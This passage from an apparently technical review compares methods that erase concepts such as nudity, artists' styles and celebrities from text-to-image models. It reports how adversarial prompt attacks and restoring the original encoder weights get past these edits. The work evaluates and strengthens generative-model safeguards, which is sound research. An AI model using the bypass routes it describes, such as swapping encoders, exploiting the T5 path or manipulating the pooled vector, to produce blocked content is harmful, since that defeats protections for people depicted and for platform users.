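| 11 | 4.83% | 29.61 | 3.54% | 29.52 |
| 12 | 13.10% | 29.99 | 2.47% | 30.14 |

Editing late layers preserves ordinary captions far better than editing early ones, and the gap is much too large to be chance. The comparison could be complicated, though, if Lee and colleagues used a strength of 500 at every depth, because the push may then have been much stronger relative to an early layer's vectors.

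The choice among the late layers is less certain. Lee and colleagues consider the last layer's self-attention the best option, with 2.47% nudity and a score of 30.14. When they repeated that version with other random seeds, nudity ranged from 2.04% to 3.33% and the score from 29.64 to 30.14. Layer 11, at 3.54% and 29.52, is just outside both ranges. The feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 12 do clearly worse on nudity. The "bag of concepts" doesn't explain this, since they are just as late.

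### HiRM on styles, objects and nudity

On UnlearnCanvas, Lee and colleagues report the following percentages. The averages also include cross-domain retention.

| Method | Style: removed | Other styles kept | Average | Object: removed | Other objects kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (generator) | 98.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 64.1 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 96.4 | 93.9 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
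| HiRM-R | 95.5 | 89.3 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 98.2 | 94.7 |
| HiRM-S | 96.2 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 96.2 | 97.8 | 96.9 |

All three encoder edits do well, and Diff-QuickFix is at least as good as HiRM for styles. So for concepts with a name and a distinctive look, it makes little difference whether the loss is computed at the first layer or the last.

The object results need careful interpretation because HiRM-S used targets such as "Elephant", which is not among the benchmark's 20 objects. If a prompt for a dog now produces an elephant, the classifier has no label for it, and the image counts as a success unless the classifier labels it "Dogs". This is a fair test of removal, but a user who asked for a dog on a beach may not accept an elephant as a substitute.

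A separate measurement compares the encoder's 50 most active units before and after HiRM removes Van Gogh. For a Van Gogh prompt, the overlap (shared units divided by all units in either list) was 0.09 in the first layer and 0.14 in the last, but it was high for the other 50 styles. The overlap doesn't measure changes in how strongly a unit responds, so it could miss smaller disturbances.

HiRM removes nudity more thoroughly than Diff-QuickFix and lowers the CLIP score less. HiRM-S reduced the nudity rate on all of I2P from 17.80% to 0.66%, compared with 2.02% for Diff-QuickFix. Its CLIP score was 0.306, compared with 0.289 for Diff-QuickFix and 0.315 for the unedited model. HiRM-S also stopped nearly all the Ring-A-Bell prompts, but UnlearnDiffAtk still produced nudity from 19.01% of its prompts with HiRM-S and 22.54% with HiRM-R, compared with 53.52% for Diff-QuickFix and 78.17% for the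 unedited model. The edited encoder can therefore still produce embeddings that lead the generator to produce nudity, and an attacker with access to the weights can find wordings that do this for about one prompt in five.

Erasing several concepts at once is harder. Lee and colleagues trained a separate set of weight changes for each of six styles and averaged them. The merged encoder removed the six styles in 88.33% of pictures and kept the objects in 98.80%, but it kept other styles in only 65.56%. Lee and colleagues blame the crude averaging and expect a better merging method to help, but they have not tested one.

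### TEA's training

TEA, the method from Farashah and colleagues, trains all the encoder's layers and adds explicit protection for harmless prompts. Its training data for nudity consists of 50 prompts that a language model wrote, each paired with five anchors, for a total of 250 pairs. For example, two of the anchors for "nude woman standing in lake" are "woman wading in lake wearing swimsuit" and "explorer beside water in hiking clothes".

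A second, very small network, the discriminator $D$, looks at one token embedding at a time and estimates the probability that it came from a nudity prompt. The two networks then train in turns. The discriminator learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and the encoder learns to defeat it, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{enc}} = \lambda_{\text{adv}}\, \operatorname*{mean}_t \bigl[-\log\bigl(1 - D(h_t^{c})\bigr)\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\, \operatorname*{mean}_t \bigl[1 - \cos(h_t^{a},\, h_t^{a,\text{orig}})\bigr]$$

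Here $h_t^{c}$ is a token embedding from a nudity prompt, $h_t^{a}$ is one from an anchor, and $h_t^{a,\text{orig}}$ is the same anchor token's embedding in the original encoder. The logarithm contributes 2.3 if the discriminator assigns a 90% probability that a token comes from a nudity prompt, and 0.69 if it assigns 50%, which is no better than guessing. The second term penalizes the encoder for rotating the anchors' embeddings away from their original directions. Farashah and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_{\text{pres}}$ to 1.

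The discriminator receives the current encoder's representations of the anchors. When Farashah and colleagues used the original encoder's representations instead, the discriminator quickly became too good to give the encoder useful guidance. With the current encoder's representations, training takes two passes through the data, about 16 updates, and finishes in five seconds.

Both losses skip the padding, which includes most of the end-of-text embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The edit still works, presumably because the same weights compute all of these embeddings, so a change trained at the first end-of-text token carries over to the rest. When the prompt embedding is edited directly, a change to one row doesn't carry over to the others, so the edit must address every row.

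### What the anchors do

TEA uses the anchors only to give the discriminator examples of harmless embeddings, and never pulls a nudity prompt towards a particular anchor. To test how much the anchors' wording matters, Farashah and colleagues made a second set by deleting the nudity term without replacing it, so "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach". Average attack success rose from 1.14% to 2.50%, and the CLIP score stayed at 30.65 on 1,000 captions. Mentioning clothing in the anchors therefore helps a little, perhaps because a prompt such as "a woman taking a bath" still suggests nudity after the deletion.

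The balance between the two losses matters more. Raising $\lambda_{\text{pres}}$ from 0.5 to 2 increased the CLIP score from 30.34 to 30.97, but also the success rate of the MMA-Diffusion attack from 1.9% to 11.2%. Anchors close to the concept probably make this conflict worse, since the encoder has to keep the embedding of "woman in swimsuit" in place while moving that of "nude woman" somewhere very similar.

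### TEA on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Farashah and colleagues tested TEA with fixed prompts from three attacks. On average, 92.58% of the prompts produced nudity in the unedited model, and 1.14% did after the edit. The CLIP score on 5,000 COCO captions fell from 31.45 to 30.72. On I2P, NudeNet found eight exposed body parts in 4,703 pictures, a reduction of more than 99%. The edit also removed male nudity, although most of the training prompts described women.

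They then erased one, five or ten celebrities at once, with a separate discriminator for each celebrity. A face classifier recognised the erased celebrities in fewer than 1% of their pictures. It recognised 100 people who had not been erased in 89.8% of their pictures before any edit, 89.7% after one celebrity was erased and 82.6% after ten were erased.

The classifier also fails on pictures without a face, so low recognition alone doesn't show that an edit removed an identity. At least 96.8% of TEA's pictures of erased celebrities still contained a face, compared with 66% to 73.6% of ESD's. TEA therefore seems to change who is in the picture, while ESD lowers recognition partly by leaving people out.

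GLoCE adds a small switchable module to the generator for each erased concept. Even with ten modules, it kept the other celebrities almost as recognisable as before. It still left 5.2% of the erased celebrities recognisable, and it slows generation by about 20%. Each module acts only where it detects its own concept, which protects harmless prompts much as the checks in projection methods do. TEA has no such switch, and its changes affect every prompt to some degree.

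The same difference appears with painters. When Farashah and colleagues erased Van Gogh, TEA changed images in his style by an LPIPS distance of 0.40 and images in other artists' styles by 0.18. With UCE, the distances were 0.25 and 0.05. LPIPS doesn't measure whether the other artists' styles became less recognisable, and some of the 0.18 may be harmless changes in composition. Still, TEA's preservation loss used only anchors for the target's prompts, so training didn't specifically protect other artists such as Monet.

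### AdvUnlearn and DES

AdvUnlearn and DES also retrain the whole text encoder. AdvUnlearn uses adversarial training, searching for prompts that bring the concept back and training the encoder to resist them. DES, an embedding distortion method against sexual content, moves unsafe embeddings towards safe ones from a large stored collection. Farashah and colleagues ran both methods alongside their own, TEA, so the comparison is not independent. They report training times of about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn and 90 seconds for DES.

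The table shows erasure and preservation results for all the encoder edits with comparable tests on nudity. The HiRM and TEA papers both used MMA-Diffusion prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4. CLIP scores are multiplied by 100.

| Paper with the test | Encoder | MMA-Diffusion prompts that produced nudity | CLIP score on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiRM | original | 67.90% | 31.5 |
| HiRM | Diff-QuickFix | 21.20% | 28.9 |
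| HiRM | HiRM-R | 8.00% | 30.4 |
| HiRM | HiRM-S | 3.30% | 30.6 |
| TEA | original | 93.20% | 31.45 |
| TEA | AdvUnlearn | 2.10% | 29.17 |
| TEA | DES | 1.50% | 30.48 |
| TEA | TEA | 1.20% | 30.72 |

The numbers are comparable only within each paper, because even the unedited model has very different attack rates in the two tests. Both tests used NudeNet with a threshold of 0.45, but the detectors may have counted different body parts. Neither group tested the other's method, so it is unknown whether TEA is more robust than HiRM.

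In the TEA tests, the three methods are about equally good at erasure. Across all three attacks, about 18 of 1,379 prompts succeeded against TEA, 19 against DES and 25 against AdvUnlearn, as calculated from the published percentages. The methods differ more in preservation, with CLIP score falling by 2.28 points for AdvUnlearn, 0.97 for DES and 0.73 for TEA. AdvUnlearn's training against optimised attacks brought no visible benefit here and did more harm to ordinary captions. But a fixed set of prompts is an easy test for a method built to resist an active attacker, and AdvUnlearn might compare better under a longer attack.

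Farashah and colleagues ran attacks that had access to the edited weights. With ten celebrities erased, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered an identity in 4% of its attempts against TEA, 6% against AdvUnlearn and DES, and 38% against GLoCE. Each method faced only 50 attempts, so TEA's lead over the other two encoder edits is one successful attempt. The much larger gap to GLoCE suggests that GLoCE's modules are easier to bypass than a retrained encoder.

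DES did poorly on Van Gogh, changing the pictures by an LPIPS distance of only 0.16, compared with 0.40 for both TEA and AdvUnlearn. It was designed for sexual content, so this result is weak evidence of how well it works on that content.

### If someone puts the original encoder back

The most serious objection to all these methods is that the generator can still draw the concept, so anyone with the model's files can undo the edit by restoring OpenAI's published encoder. This takes no training and no skill in attacking networks. Farashah and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who change the weights, including those who retrain an edited encoder on a few examples to recover the concept.

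How much this matters depends on who has the model files. Users of a hosted service can send only prompts, so they can't swap the encoder, and Lee and colleagues intend HiRM mainly for providers and platforms that control the model. If a model is already public in its unedited form, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 is, people can also undo an edit to its generator by downloading the old one. The objection is strongest for a new model that a developer releases only after editing, because people can download a clean copy of a standard CLIP encoder but not of the new generator.

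These edits are also attractive because encoders are easy to swap. Lee and colleagues put a HiRM encoder into a version of Stable Diffusion that someone else had fine-tuned to make more pleasing pictures. In their examples, prompts for dogs no longer produced dogs, while cats and lakes looked the same as before. The original encoder works just as well in all such variants.

As long as the edited encoder stays in place, the untouched generator seems to follow its output. Lee and colleagues had the original model begin a picture of an erased object and the model with the HiRM-S encoder finish it. A classifier recognised the object in 9.4% of the results, compared with 42.7% for UCE. When they added extra noise during generation, which can bring back concepts that an edit has only suppressed, the classifier recognised the object in 7.0% of the results for HiRM-S and 21.9% for UCE. Some methods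 that retrain the generator resisted both attacks better than HiRM-S, but they did much more damage to unrelated concepts. STEREO, for instance, kept 52.8% of them recognisable, compared with 81.1% for HiRM-S. The results suggest that the generator can still draw the erased concept but rarely does so without guidance from the encoder.

### Editing both parts

A developer can respond to the objection by editing the generator too. Lee and colleagues combined HiRM-R with ESD on Flux, both targeting nudity. Of the shorter Ring-A-Bell prompts, 41.05% got past ESD alone, 37.89% got past HiRM-R alone, and 12.63% got past the combination. Adding HiRM-R to ESD barely changed the CLIP score, from 0.307 to 0.306. If the two edits failed independently, about 16% of prompts would get past both, which is close to the measured rate. Putting the original encoder back would still raise the rate to 41.05%,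 because only the generator edit would remain, and in this case it is weak.

Lee and colleagues also combined HiRM-S with SPEED, a method that changes the U-Net's weights while trying to leave a list of other concepts unaffected. This time the two edits had different targets. SPEED erased 50 celebrities, and HiRM-S erased nudity:

| Measure | SPEED alone | HiRM-S alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased celebrities recognised | 3.46% | – | 3.64% |
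| Other celebrities recognised | 88.48% | – | 79.30% |
| Nudity on I2P | – | 0.66% | 0.43% |
| Nudity on MMA-Diffusion prompts | – | 3.30% | 1.70% |

Both erasures still worked when the methods were combined, but recognition of the other celebrities fell by more than nine points. The edit against nudity evidently changed the embeddings of famous people's names. HiRM may have caused all the damage directly, or it may have weakened SPEED's protection. SPEED protects concepts by their vectors, and if Lee and colleagues computed that protection with the original encoder, the edited encoder's vectors would no longer match it exactly. Optimising SPEED again with the edited encoder would show which explanation is right.

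The objection about restoring the encoder still applies to this combination, because only the encoder edit deals with nudity. Restoring the original encoder would bring the nudity back, though the celebrities would stay erased.

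## Tests on models with other or several text encoders

Most of the evidence on removing concepts comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose generator receives the whole prompt as a single matrix from one CLIP encoder. In newer models, the prompt usually reaches the generator by more than one route, so a concept edited out of one may still get through another.

### Two routes into Flux

In Flux, T5 supplies the token embeddings, which join the image patches in a single sequence. CLIP supplies only a pooled vector. Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, write the two inputs as

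$$s = [\text{T5}(p),\; x], \qquad y = \text{MLP}(t, \text{CLIP}(p))$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $x$ the image patches, $t$ the denoising time and MLP a small network. The vector $y$ then rescales and shifts the whole sequence throughout the generator:

$$\text{Mod}(s, y) = \alpha(y) \cdot s + \beta(y)$$

A token embedding can affect one region of the picture more than another because patches can attend to it by different amounts, while the pooled vector applies the same scaling and shift everywhere.

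Infinity is an autoregressive model, which predicts a picture piece by piece from coarse to fine instead of removing noise. Its text encoder is Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google trained further to follow instructions.

| Generator | Token embeddings | Pooled vector | Text vectors during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | none | fixed |
| Flux | T5 | CLIP | change from layer to layer |
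| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | CLIP and T5 | CLIP | change from layer to layer |
| Infinity | Flan-T5 | Flan-T5, used only at the start | fixed |

In Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text vectors change from layer to layer, which makes it harder to predict what an edit will do. To find the layers where the text matters most, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, set the keys and values of three neighbouring attention layers to zero and measured how far the CLIP score fell on 100 COCO captions. The score fell most at layers 1 to 3 in Flux and at layers 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. An edited embedding therefore reaches the most influential layers almost unchanged in Flux, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5 it first mixes with image information over many layers.

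### What each encoder contributes

Starodubcev and colleagues measured the importance of each route by removing one at a time. They used 1,000 short prompts of 10 tokens and 1,000 long ones of 77 tokens. They tested FLUX schnell and HiDream-Fast, a generator that relies on Meta's language model Llama as well as CLIP. These are the CLIP scores, multiplied by 100:

| Generator and prompts | Intact | Without CLIP's pooled vector | Without the language model |
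|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX schnell, short | 30.1 | 29.0 | 28.9 (no T5) |
| FLUX schnell, long | 33.1 | 32.8 | 30.7 (no T5) |
| HiDream-Fast, short | 30.3 | 30.3 | 20.2 (no Llama) |
| HiDream-Fast, long | 32.9 | 32.9 | 16.8 (no Llama) |

For short prompts in FLUX schnell, removing CLIP lowered the CLIP score about as much as removing T5, so either encoder alone can convey much of a short prompt. The CLIP score may overstate CLIP's contribution, since a CLIP network also computes it. On ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, the score for short prompts fell from 6.2 to 4.5 without CLIP and to 1.5 without T5. For long prompts, removing CLIP made almost no difference on either measure. Starodubcev and colleagues report that the pooled vector is similarly inactive in FLUX Kontext, a model that edits pictures from written instructions.

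HiDream-Fast relies almost entirely on Llama for ordinary prompts, so erasing a concept from CLIP would achieve nothing. The edit would have to change Llama's embeddings, which also carry nearly everything else in the prompt.

A vector that contributes nothing in ordinary use can still affect the picture if someone exaggerates it. Starodubcev and colleagues add the difference between the vectors for two opposite prompts:

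$$\hat{y} = y(p, t) + w\,\bigl(y(p_+, t) - y(p_-, t)\bigr)$$

Using "long hair" as $p_+$ and "short hair" as $p_-$ gives the person in the picture longer hair. In HiDream, a similar shift towards better aesthetics produced pictures that people judged more attractive than the originals in 60% of comparisons. An edit that ignores the pooled vector may therefore stop ordinary prompts but not someone who can manipulate the generator's inputs.

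### An edited CLIP encoder in Flux

Lee and colleagues took the CLIP encoder that HiRM-R had edited against nudity and put it into Flux1.dev without further training. They left T5 unchanged. The Ring-A-Bell sets contain prompts of 16, 38 and 77 tokens:

| Edit | Ring-16 | Ring-38 | Ring-77 | MMA-Diffusion | I2P | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.42% | 87.37% | 87.37% | 25.40% | 4.49% | 0.308 |
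| Diff-QuickFix, CLIP only | 57.89% | 51.58% | 64.21% | 12.20% | 4.44% | 0.306 |
| HiRM-R, CLIP only | 37.89% | 38.95% | 44.21% | 9.70% | 3.23% | 0.308 |
| EraseAnything, generator | 29.47% | 24.21% | 26.32% | 6.60% | 2.64% | 0.305 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, none of the Ring-16 prompts got past HiRM-R. The edited CLIP encoder evidently no longer conveys nudity for those prompts, so most of the 37.89% that succeed in Flux probably do so through T5.

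The large drop from 88.42% is more surprising, because the pooled vector has little effect for most prompts. The choice of prompts may explain part of the drop. Ring-A-Bell searches for strings whose CLIP embeddings resemble the concept, and T5 may encode much less of the concept from them. On I2P, which contains prompts written by real users, the nudity rate fell by only 28%, compared with 57% on Ring-16. HiRM-R also replaces the pooled vector for nudity prompts with an unusual one, which could disrupt the image more than a zero vector would. Setting the pooled vector to zero for the same prompts would show how much of the drop comes from removing information.

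The unchanged CLIP score is only weak evidence that the edit is precise. Deleting the pooled vector lowered FLUX schnell's score by only 1.1 points on short prompts, so considerable damage to the CLIP encoder could go unnoticed in Flux. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the same encoder encodes the whole prompt for the generator, HiRM-R lowered the CLIP score by 0.011.

Blocking both routes works much better. EraseAnything retrains parts of Flux's generator, which also receives T5's embeddings. When Lee and colleagues combined EraseAnything with the HiRM-R encoder, the attack success rate on Ring-16 fell from 29.47% to 3.16%, and the CLIP score stayed at 0.305. As with the man's glasses in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an edit has to cover every source of the concept.

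### Does T5 spread a concept more widely?

If much of a concept reaches the image generator through T5, an edit must be able to find it in T5's embeddings. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, argue that this is harder than finding it in CLIP's. They measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of different prompts about nudity. In CLIP the embeddings were highly similar and formed a tight cluster, while in T5 the similarities were substantially lower and more varied. Choi and Yoon conclude that T5 spreads the concept over many directions, and they suggest this is why SAFREE and Semantic Surgery perform poorly on models that use T5.

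The comparison does not establish this, because two prompts can be similar for reasons unrelated to nudity. Suppose each embedding has length 1 and consists of three perpendicular parts: one that all prompts share, with length $a$, one for the concept, with length $b$, and a remainder that is unrelated from prompt to prompt. The cosine between two nudity prompts is then

$$\cos = a^2 + b^2$$

| Hypothetical encoder | Shared by all prompts, $a^2$ | Concept, $b^2$ | Similarity |
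|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The second encoder has the lower similarity, yet the concept takes up six times as much of its embeddings as of the first encoder's and would be easier to find. CLIP's embeddings have a large common component, which could account for part of their high similarity. A better test would pair each nudity prompt with a clothed version and check whether the differences between their embeddings point in the same direction.

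Other results on T5 are more encouraging. SAEdit and the steering vectors of Ekin and Gandelsman both change a smile or an age by editing a few T5 token embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues found that a single token was sufficient for far more items in T5 than in CLIP, which fits poorly with Choi and Yoon's description of CLIP as the encoder that keeps concepts localised. However, it is harder to predict which token will be sufficient in T5.

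### SAFREE and Semantic Surgery on T5

Choi and Yoon also applied both methods to T5's embeddings directly. They tested two faster descendants of Flux, FLUX.1-lite with 8 denoising steps and a distilled model called MeanFlow with 4. The table gives the share of pictures with the unwanted content:

| Generator and prompts | Unedited | SAFREE | Semantic Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-lite, Ring-A-Bell nudity | 64.6% | 64.6% | 62.0% |
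| FLUX.1-lite, MMA-Diffusion nudity | 66.5% | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| MeanFlow, Ring-A-Bell nudity | 70.9% | 57.0% | 50.6% |
| MeanFlow, MMA-Diffusion nudity | 41.7% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| MeanFlow, Ring-A-Bell violence | 80.8% | 81.6% | 80.8% |

On FLUX.1-lite, neither method had a noticeable effect. The edited runs used at most 256 T5 tokens and the unedited ones 512. That change alone moved the Ring-A-Bell rate from 64.6% to 65.8%, so differences of a point or two between edited and unedited runs mean little.

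Both methods prevented some of the nudity on MeanFlow. MeanFlow is also a version of Flux that uses T5, so the geometry of T5's embeddings cannot fully explain the failure on FLUX.1-lite. The two generators probably respond differently to the same kind of edit.

The results suggest another explanation for Semantic Surgery's weakness, that its threshold for editing a prompt was too high for T5. The method edits a prompt only when the prompt's cosine with the concept direction exceeds this threshold, and the cosines are generally lower in T5. If Choi and Yoon kept a threshold suited to CLIP, most harmful prompts would pass unedited. On violent prompts in MeanFlow, the method's success rate and average violence score both match the unedited model's to three decimals, so it probably edited none of them. On MMA-Diffusion prompts, the success rate fell by the equivalent of one picture in 400. A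 lower threshold might fix the problem without any change to the subtraction.

SAFREE did little to prevent nudity in FLUX.1-lite but lowered the CLIP score on ordinary COCO captions from 0.260 to 0.245. The original SAFREE paper reports a drop of only 0.002 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAFREE selects tokens that stand out from the rest of their prompt, and in T5 this rule apparently selects many harmless ones.

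Editing the text embedding can still work in FLUX.1-lite if the edit is better guided. STG adjusts the embedding during generation, using a detector's output on the unfinished picture to choose the change. In Choi and Yoon's test, it lowered the share of violent pictures from 82.4% to 48.8% and left the CLIP score at 0.260. It did not reduce nudity, and Choi and Yoon note that STG doesn't change the embedding when its detector finds no nudity in the unfinished picture. On MeanFlow, where STG had just four steps in which to make changes, it lowered the share of violent pictures only from 80.8% to 76.0%.

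Choi and Yoon's own method, VESFlow, leaves the prompt embedding unchanged and steers the image away from what a detector classifies as unsafe. It reduced nudity on the Ring-A-Bell prompts to 26.6% in FLUX.1-lite and 15.2% in MeanFlow. Because they developed VESFlow, they had an interest in showing that embedding edits are insufficient.

### TEA on Stable Diffusion 3.5

Retraining the encoders gave better results than editing the embeddings of each prompt. Farashah and colleagues applied TEA to the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and compared it with SAFREE and DES on fixed adversarial prompts for nudity:

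| Measure | Unedited | SAFREE | DES | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 43.30% | 23.10% | 17.70% | 5.40% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 37.97% | 26.58% | 32.91% | 6.33% |
| P4D | 47.11% | 25.62% | 23.97% | 10.74% |
| Average of the three | 42.79% | 25.10% | 24.86% | 7.49% |
| CLIP score, COCO captions | 32.25 | 31.88 | 32.12 | 31.13 |

TEA was clearly the best at erasure and the worst at preservation. Its CLIP score fell by 1.12 points, more than in Stable Diffusion 1.4, even though it removed less of the nudity here. DES was almost as thorough as TEA on the older model, but here it stopped fewer than half of the otherwise successful attacks. A method's results with CLIP alone therefore don't reliably predict how well it will work with several encoders.

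SAFREE had moderate success on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but failed on FLUX.1-lite. This could be because Stable Diffusion 3.5 gets some of its token embeddings from CLIP, for which Yoon and colleagues designed SAFREE. The prompts and settings also differed.

Farashah and colleagues then erased Van Gogh's style and measured how much the pictures changed. With TEA, the LPIPS distance was 0.46 for Van Gogh prompts and 0.26 for other artists. With SAFREE, it was 0.41 for Van Gogh and 0.49 for the others, so SAFREE changed the pictures for other artists more than those for Van Gogh. TEA was less selective with Kelly McKernan's style, at 0.39 for her prompts and 0.30 for the others.

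The encoders that TEA aligned for Stable Diffusion 3.5 also lowered attack success in FLUX.1-dev on all three sets of prompts, without further training. Since FLUX.1-dev has a different generator, this suggests that TEA changed how the encoders represent nudity and did not just exploit a peculiarity of one generator.

### BLOCK

Kumar and colleagues intervene just after the encoder. Before T5's embeddings enter the sequence, a layer converts them to the length that the generator uses. The method, called BLOCK (Bottleneck-Layer-Oriented-Concept-Knockout), replaces this layer with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles the sparse autoencoders that other researchers have used to find concept directions, but it learns to predict another layer's output instead of rebuilding its own input. For a token embedding $x$,

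$$z = \text{Top-}k(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ should match the original layer's output. Only $k = 32$ units can be active for any token, and the total number of units is 16 times the embedding dimension.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux also have a small network that processes the pooled vector, and BLOCK replaces this too. Kumar and colleagues found that they could not suppress concepts effectively in these models without replacing it, whereas in Infinity editing the main layer was enough. This is further evidence that the pooled vector can carry a concept, even if removing the vector leaves most long prompts unaffected.

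To erase Van Gogh, BLOCK encodes his name and records which units are active at each of its tokens. It then overwrites the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that belong to those units, so that the name produces the same output as an empty token. If unit $i$ has the value $z_t^{(i)}$ for the name, BLOCK pairs it with a unit $\pi(i)$ that is active for the empty token and sets

$$W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} \leftarrow \frac{z_{\varnothing}^{(\pi(i))}}{z_t^{(i)} + \varepsilon}\; W_{\text{dec}}^{(\pi(i))}$$

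where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Take a small case with two active units per token. Suppose "Gogh" activates unit 1 with the value 2 and unit 2 with the value 4, while the empty token activates unit 3 with the value 1 and unit 4 with the value 3. BLOCK replaces column 1 with half of column 3, and column 2 with three quarters of column 4. The output for "Gogh" is now

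$$2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,W^{(3)} + 4 \cdot \tfrac{3}{4}\,W^{(4)} = W^{(3)} + 3\,W^{(4)}$$

which is exactly the output for the empty token. It makes no difference which units BLOCK pairs together, and random pairings changed the results by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The edit redirects every unit that is active for the name, whether or not it is specific to Van Gogh. If unit 1 also responds to "Monet", part of Monet's embedding turns into part of an empty token. How well the edit preserves other concepts therefore depends on how well training has separated the concepts.

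Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of adding two terms to the transcoder's basic reconstruction loss, using the smaller Infinity model with two billion parameters. One term repeats the reconstruction with four times as many active units, and the other trains units that have stopped responding. Without these terms, BLOCK removed styles just as well (in 88.6% of pictures, compared with 86.8% with them), but in other tests of the same edit the right object appeared in only 59.9% of pictures, compared with 90.3% with them. The transcoder trained only to copy the layer's output evidently mixed concepts that the full version kept separate.

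### Why BLOCK leaves the encoder alone

The main reason is that an attacker could undo an edit to the text encoder by putting back the published T5 or CLIP weights. This would not undo BLOCK's edit, because BLOCK changes a layer that belongs to the generator. Deleting the transcoder would not help an attacker either, because the generator needs some layer in that position.

Kumar and colleagues overstate the edit's permanence when they call it non-removable. Anyone can copy the original layer back from the public versions of Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. If a new model were released only in edited form, someone might still recover the concept by retraining the layer. The reported attacks change only the prompt, so they don't test this.

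The position also lets a developer train the transcoder without generating pictures. The developer runs a collection of prompts through the encoder and the original layer, saves the inputs and outputs, and trains the transcoder on these pairs. Training takes from about 11 minutes for the smaller Infinity model to 101 minutes for Stable Diffusion 3.5. After that, erasing each concept takes about a second or less. The transcoder adds 0.17 to 0.60 seconds to the time it takes to generate each picture.

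BLOCK edits the generator's weights, but its results are also evidence about the encoder's embeddings. It finds the concept in the encoder's output, before the text interacts with the image.

### How well BLOCK removes styles and objects

Kumar and colleagues based their tests on UnlearnCanvas, with its 20 objects and ten visually distinct styles. The benchmark's own style classifier recognised at most about 6% of the styles in pictures from the newer models, so they used LLaVA, a vision-language model, instead. The table compares how often it recognised the intended style or object:

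| Generator | Styles, unedited | Erased style | Other styles | Objects, unedited | Erased object | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1% | 30.4% | 67.3% | 94.3% | 32.0% | 93.0% |
| Flux | 31.8% | 11.4% | 36.1% | 95.3% | 6.8% | 96.6% |
| Infinity-2B | 38.8% | 13.2% | 39.6% | 95.6% | 8.8% | 84.5% |
| Infinity-8B | 63.2% | 14.6% | 63.7% | 96.4% | 9.8% | 95.7% |

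The published removal rate for styles in Flux is 88.6%, but LLaVA failed to recognise the style in 68.2% of Flux's pictures before any edit. The object results are more informative because the unedited models almost always drew the right object. In Flux and the larger Infinity model, BLOCK removed one object and kept nearly all the others. After BLOCK, Stable Diffusion 3.5 still drew the erased object in about a third of its pictures. UCE reduced this to 15.6% but preserved fewer of the other objects (82.2%).

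Other styles appear slightly more recognisable after the edit than before in all four models. Erasing one style is unlikely to improve the rest, so differences of up to five points may reflect how the researchers measured recognisability.

They also had two people check LLaVA on 100 pictures. The raters agreed that 89 showed the intended style, and LLaVA recognised it in 84 of these. But LLaVA recognised at most 63.2% of styles in the main tests, so the pictures in this check must have been easier. The check doesn't measure how often LLaVA reports a style that isn't there.

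On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Kumar and colleagues compared BLOCK with six other methods, including AdaVD, which projects a concept out of the values that the generator's attention layers compute from the text. AdaVD left the erased object recognisable in 38.6% of pictures and kept 86.6% of the others. BLOCK did somewhat better on both measures.

BLOCK was less successful with styles missing from the transcoder's training prompts. When Kumar and colleagues trained the transcoder on five styles and erased the other five in Stable Diffusion 3.5, LLaVA still recognised the erased style in 47.4% of pictures and the remaining styles in 51.0%. The unedited model's average over all ten styles was 62.1%, so the edit reduced recognition of the erased style only modestly. The transcoder had evidently not learned separate units for styles it had never seen. This matters for a developer who cannot list in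 advance every artist who might ask for removal.

### BLOCK against nudity and adversarial prompts

For nudity, Kumar and colleagues counted the body parts that a detector found in images Flux generated from I2P prompts. BLOCK reduced the count from 605 to 153, EraseAnything to 199, and UCE to 173. BLOCK raised FID from 21.32 to 22.78, while UCE raised it to 30.71.

Adversarial prompts got past BLOCK more often:

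| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 3.5, unedited | With BLOCK | Flux, unedited | With BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 58.08% | 25.21% | 28.43% | 15.62% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 61.48% | 37.21% | 30.11% | 18.89% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 63.74% | 34.69% | 29.19% | 12.32% |

BLOCK roughly halved the success of these attacks. In Farashah and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA reduced Ring-A-Bell's success to a sixth of its original rate. The two groups started from different attack success rates, so only the proportional reductions can be compared, and only roughly. TEA may have done better because it aligns whole prompts, whereas BLOCK chooses its units from the tokens that name the concept, and an adversarial prompt can evoke the concept with other tokens that activate different units.

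## Damage to related and unrelated prompts

An edit that blocks more wordings of a concept usually has to change more embeddings, including some from prompts for other concepts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) reports such a tension between resisting adversarial prompts and avoiding side effects.

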